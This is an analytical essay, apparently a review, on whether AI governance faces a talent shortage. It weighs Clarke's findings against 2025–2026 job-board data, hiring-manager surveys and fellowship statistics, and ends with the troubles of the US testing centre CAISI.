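In a made-up example, a field-builder can help ten people train for either an advertised job or one that may appear later. If eight would have trained successfully for the advertised job anyway, the help produces two more qualified people. If only one would have trained successfully for the future job without help, the help produces nine more, but they are useful only if the job appears. With a one-in-five chance of that, the expected gain is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 people, slightly less than two. With a one-in-three chance,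 the expected gain is three, so training for the future job is the better choice.

Now suppose people train badly without help, and only four of the ten would have qualified for the advertised job. Helping them produces six more qualified people. To match that, the future job would need a two-in-three chance of appearing.

Clarke's own report supports the counterpoint. Employers told him that junior researchers spent too much effort learning who was doing what and too little on writing and facts. People who trained efficiently for advertised jobs would not make that mistake. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that an accurate account of what employers want has some value even if it goes out of date.

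80,000 Hours takes a position between the two. In 2023 it advised people early in their careers to build skills, connections and credentials that they could use when an opportunity came, rather than aim for a specific job that they expected to be important. This advice works well for general skills such as writing, but is less helpful to someone deciding whether to spend two years on semiconductors.

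Clarke was also unsure how far the field had settled on which questions to work on. If most of the valuable work was well-defined tasks that sensible outsiders could do, the field could grow quickly and recruit people who were good at getting such tasks done. But if the important work was still deciding what the tasks should be, the field needed more people with an aptitude for macrostrategy, and perhaps slower growth. He suspected, without much confidence, that misjudging this was one of the main ways the field could go wrong.

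### Founders, mentors and cheap experiments

Because some AI governance jobs are never advertised, Clarke wanted more people to prepare deliberately to be founders, by which he meant people who start and lead new teams, including teams inside existing institutions. In a crisis, many more teams in labs, governments and think tanks might affect what happens with AI, and he wanted thoughtful, cautious people to run them. Founders would need to be good at strategy, management and the team's work, and those inside existing institutions would also have to win over colleagues. By 2026 GovAI had a programme for founders.

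Clarke also suggested preparing for the crisis itself. Senior people would be too busy to consult, so others should learn to form their own views, practise making decisions under pressure and think harder about worst cases. He wondered whether people should specialise less, since a crisis might require someone to juggle six different tasks. That would have contradicted his advice to know one or two subjects deeply, and he concluded that specialising was probably too valuable for this concern to change his advice much.

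His other main proposal concerned mentorship. He thought that even a little attention from an established researcher can bring a newcomer up to speed, and that mentors learn whether they themselves would make good managers. But these benefits are hard to see and take time to appear, so busy people probably mentor too little. Clarke considered the problem urgent because he expected the number of AI governance jobs to rise dramatically over the next few years. He proposed a very short survey asking established people how many hours a month they spent mentoring. Those willing to do more could mentor someone on a summer programme, ask GovAI for names from its list of would-be research assistants, or publicly offer a half-hour call to anyone who wrote a good review of a certain report.

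He also wanted to know how many strong applicants fellowships were turning away, because that would show whether the fellowships should expand. The 2026 reviewer found that most of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships linked to the AI safety community received plenty of applications, but at least a few admitted fewer people than they had room for. Extra places would help those programmes only if more applicants met their standard or if their selectors were rejecting people who already did.

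Clarke's list of other ideas includes university groups, short courses on compute and better materials for teaching people to explain their reasoning. He also liked the idea of giving candidates a problem, some resources and an internet connection, and seeing what they produced, because he thought the best way to predict whether people would succeed at a job was to have them do it. He recommended starting with ideas that were cheap to try and needed no new staff, because costs are easier to estimate than benefits and he thought cheap projects were more likely to happen.

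GovAI has since decided that some of this work does need new staff. In *Talent Program Manager* (2026), an advert with an October deadline, GovAI sought someone to design and test ways of finding and placing people. Possible first-year projects included expanding GovAI's candidate referrals, piloting a scheme for senior visitors and supporting fellows' careers after their fellowships.

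## Do later surveys and job data support it?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Clarke's main finding, that employers wanted people who could develop policy. It also suggests that he gave too little weight to experience inside government and to the shortage of people who can supervise newcomers. But most of this evidence covers AI safety as a whole, and the 2026 reviewer found almost no public information on what governance employers need.

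### Demand for policy skills

The largest dataset comes from the 80,000 Hours job board. The reviewer, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, also analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it requires. Research was the most common tag, at 43%, and policy came second at 24%. The share for policy varied a lot by employer:

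| Employer | Postings | Tagged "policy" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institutions | 386 | 212 | 55% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 131 | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 51 | 22% |
| AI labs | 645 | 90 | 14% |

More than half of all postings fall outside these four groups, mainly because the reviewer did not classify many of the smaller organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, also distorts the first row. It posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs, and only 39% of those required policy skills. Of the other 171 public-sector jobs, 128 (75%) required them.

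All four kinds of employer wanted policy skills, which fits what Clarke heard. However, the policy tag covers lobbyists and compliance staff as well as people who draft proposals. The closest match to his policy developer is probably a job tagged with both policy and research, as 414 of the 890 policy postings were. The data also can't show whether employers struggled to fill these jobs, because they don't record how many good candidates applied.

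For an 80,000 Hours survey, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations about their hiring needs. Barnes (2025) reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that the hardest candidates to find included people with policy experience, potential chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. The demand for Mandarin fits Clarke's report that Rethink Priorities wanted researchers on China. Barnes doesn't give the number of respondents behind each answer, so the four groups can't be ranked.

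MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman, who conducted them all, called the result a synthesis of impressions and warned that few of the interviews concerned governance. In reply to a reader, MATS described a demand for people who can put high-level ideas into effect in government and explain technical matters to non-technical people. These skills are very close to those of Clarke's policy developer, with some stakeholder management added.

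Two of Clarke's smaller findings look stronger now. He listed information security among the useful kinds of technical work, and 49% of the AI labs' postings required it, although a board for "AI safety and security" jobs will naturally attract such postings. He also thought weak writing held junior researchers back, and MATS says governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports.

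Clarke's interviewees apparently didn't ask for public communication skills, but demand for them has become more visible. Outreach skills appeared in 21% of postings from non-governmental organisations. In November 2026 GovAI named communications staff among the people most in demand in the field, along with operations staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals. The list omits policy researchers, but it appears in an advert for a fellowship track aimed at other kinds of work.

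The reviewer relied on Clarke for governance, so the only new evidence on that area comes from unpublished data. These data suggest a high need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The reviewer was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field.

### Experience inside government

Clarke treated institutional experience as helpful but optional, whereas MATS's interviewees considered the key gap among governance candidates to be direct government experience and a solid grasp of policy. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what tools regulators have.

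A reading list could fix much of that. But MATS thought people can't learn political timing, or how to build relationships across party lines, just by reading. It recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, and rated this far above having them do a policy project on their own.

Barnes's respondents set a lower bar. They thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty, and they counted reading, legal work and contributing to public consultations. A lawyer who had spent two years following AI bills might satisfy them and still lack what MATS's interviewees wanted. MATS did so few governance interviews that it's hard to tell whether employers disagree or were just using the word "experience" differently. Either way, a newcomer in 2026 has more reason than Clarke's readers did to look early for a government placement.

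However, some people in the field don't value a government career. Juliana, a forum commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. This is one person's experience, but if the attitude is common, some employers lack staff with government experience partly because they reject candidates who have it.

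### Supervisors, and the effect of AI on junior jobs

The central problem in the MATS report is a lack of supervisors, which had once held back Rethink Priorities. Many talented juniors are entering AI safety, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few of them well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues because mistakes would be too damaging. MATS was mainly describing technical organisations. It also found that internal limits on headcount kept some larger employers from growing when they had the capacity.

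AI may make this worse for juniors. Some teams at AI labs told MATS that how they work had "completely changed" within three years. They were moving towards AI agents that build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted bad code that someone had to rewrite later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with strategic judgement, good research taste and interpersonal skills.

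Nobody has checked this forecast yet. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally assessed them but thought its categories of researcher were still sound.

The forecast is about technical work, and how it applies to governance depends on the task. Of the aptitudes Clarke described, well-scoped research most resembles the junior work that MATS expects to shrink, while macrostrategy and stakeholder management are closer to the work it expects to grow. Juniors have often learned judgement by doing well-scoped tasks first, so employers who give those tasks to AI will need another way to train the people they want later.

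### Do training programmes favour researchers?

A former fellow argued in 2025, after about 30 hours of research, that the AI safety talent pipeline was built for the wrong people. Among more than 20 full-time fellowships, the former fellow knew of only three for non-researchers, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet the 25 effective altruism leaders in one survey had rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for.

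Many people therefore enter the field as researchers and later move into advocacy or management, where they may be weaker. The critic suggested that someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would not get into a research fellowship, might well be at the 99th in government work.

The critic also described two candidates for a senior management job. The first did a research fellowship, then became a researcher and later a research manager. The second got an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The critic feared that employers would see the first as more committed to the cause simply because a fellowship was a normal step in that person's career.

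A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would also choose the first candidate, but for another reason. The commenter argued that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, whereas a manager can't easily learn enough of the technical side to decide which projects matter. A former civil servant agreed and recalled teaching maths to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. The first commenter had hired several people with weaker signs of commitment than either candidate, but admitted that someone else reading their CVs might have rejected two or three of them.

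These replies are persuasive for jobs where the manager must judge technical research, but less so for jobs such as running a campaign in Brussels. The job data give the critic some support, since only 9% of 349 leadership postings required research skills, while 34% required policy skills and 52% management skills. Still, 80,000 Hours tags only the most important skills, and many of these leaders may need to understand research without doing it.

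The criticism also fits governance less well than other non-research work. The commenter with hiring experience pointed out that people already put a lot of effort into training government and policy experts. The reviewer guessed that several hundred people complete governance fellowships each year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 graduates expected from research fellowships in 2026. GovAI now has an Applied Track for people who want to work in areas such as communications, operations or fundraising.

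### What is a talent gap when thousands apply?

GovAI's fellowship programme receives nearly 20,000 applications a year and accepts just over 100 people, according to GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026). That is about one in 200. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes an AI safety policy fellowship that over 3,700 people applied for.

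Such rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same person can apply many times. Suppose 4,000 people each apply to five programmes with 400 places between them. The programmes receive 20,000 applications and accept 2% of them, but one person in ten gets a place. GovAI runs fellowships in London and Washington, so some people probably appear more than once in its total.

Even so, it seems odd to call this a shortage. There was an earlier debate about whether the US had a shortage of AI workers. CSET studied employment and wages from 2015 to 2019 for an AI workforce that it defined broadly enough to include about 9% of everyone employed in the US. It found signs that demand exceeded supply for computer research scientists, whose pay and numbers had grown very fast. It also found that universities and other training routes were responding to demand for software developers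 and data scientists, and that there was no notable gap for project managers. The headline of Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021) sums up the general point.

Diana Gehlhaus of CSET distinguishes two kinds of shortage in *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill. In a skills shortage, too few people have the skill, often because it takes years to learn. In a local shortage, the people exist but a particular employer or city can't get them, perhaps because it pays badly, recruits poorly or asks for an unusually specific background. CSET's numbers don't measure shortages in AI governance, a tiny and mostly donor-funded field, but the distinction applies to any employer.

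At least four different problems could lie behind a complaint about talent in AI governance, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Problem | What happens in a hiring round | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few applicants | Few people apply, even when the job is well advertised | Outreach or better pay |
| Too few who meet the bar | Many apply, but few do well on a realistic test of the work | Training |
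| Too few supervisors | Many do well, but nobody has time to manage them | More research managers |
| Too few organisations or funds | Many do well and managers have time, but there are no posts | Grants and founders |

A general lack of applicants is the least likely of the four. Particular jobs may still have too few applicants, such as those that require Mandarin, a security clearance or European citizenship. Employers could settle this by publishing how many different people apply for each kind of job in each country.

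The evidence on how many candidates meet the bar is mixed. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study of AI safety hiring, drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately, but another organisation saw people with impressive CVs do surprisingly badly in work trials. Some governance fellowships also left places empty, which suggests that their selectors saw too few suitable people.

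A programme could test whether its cut-off is too high by admitting a few applicants at random from just below it and comparing their work a year later with that of people just above it. If both groups did equally well, the programme would be turning away people it could use. None of these studies includes this comparison.

The hiring bar also depends on the number of supervisors. An organisation with a spare manager can hire someone promising who needs six months of help, while one without must wait for someone who needs none. The second organisation will report that too few applicants are good enough, although another manager would solve its problem faster than more applicants would. According to GovAI's advert for a research manager in Washington, the manager looks after around ten fellows in each of two cohorts a year, so 100 more places a year would take about five more managers. One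 could test this explanation by checking whether organisations hire more juniors soon after a research manager arrives, as Rethink Priorities hoped to do in 2023.

Poor recruitment could produce the same complaints. One senior professional in the 2026 study went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Most of the interviewees were trying to enter the field, so the study probably gives more weight to employers' faults than to candidates' weaknesses. GovAI seems to take the problem seriously, since it was looking for a head of hiring in November 2026.

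GovAI says that more funding is available for ambitious projects than ever before, but the money may not reach them quickly. The reviewer cites Hazell, who wrote the 2023 talent profiles. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and says they are too busy to pursue every promising opportunity.

Most plausibly, junior researchers mainly face a shortage of supervisors, while employers who want experienced policy staff face a shortage of candidates. The shortage of experienced candidates will take longer to fix, because a three-month fellowship can't provide the experience people gain from several years in a ministry.

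### New organisations and government expertise

GovAI's response to the fourth problem is to pay people to start organisations. Its entrepreneur-in-residence role, which it advertised in July 2026 and was still offering in November, comes with a year's salary and about $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. GovAI takes no stake in what the founders build. It reasons that there are too few organisations to do all the important work, and Clarke likewise wanted more founders.

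One of its suggestions is an organisation that would test models below the most advanced level, because many existing testers turn down such requests. Another would address the gap in government experience by recruiting people with AI expertise, placing them in government bodies in, for example, Britain, the EU, Taiwan and South Korea, and helping them find their next job. Programmes such as TechCongress already do this in the US.

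Governments have trouble competing for such people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, notes in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal hiring is slow and that pay tops out at around $250,000, far below what AI companies offer. Britain has done better since summer 2023, when the responsible department had a single researcher on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

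The American centre, CAISI, had about $15 million in 2026. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so a lack of good people was not its main weakness. No one in the federal government or at the labs has to listen to its staff, and they had little influence when the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

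Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed the new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The administration then planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
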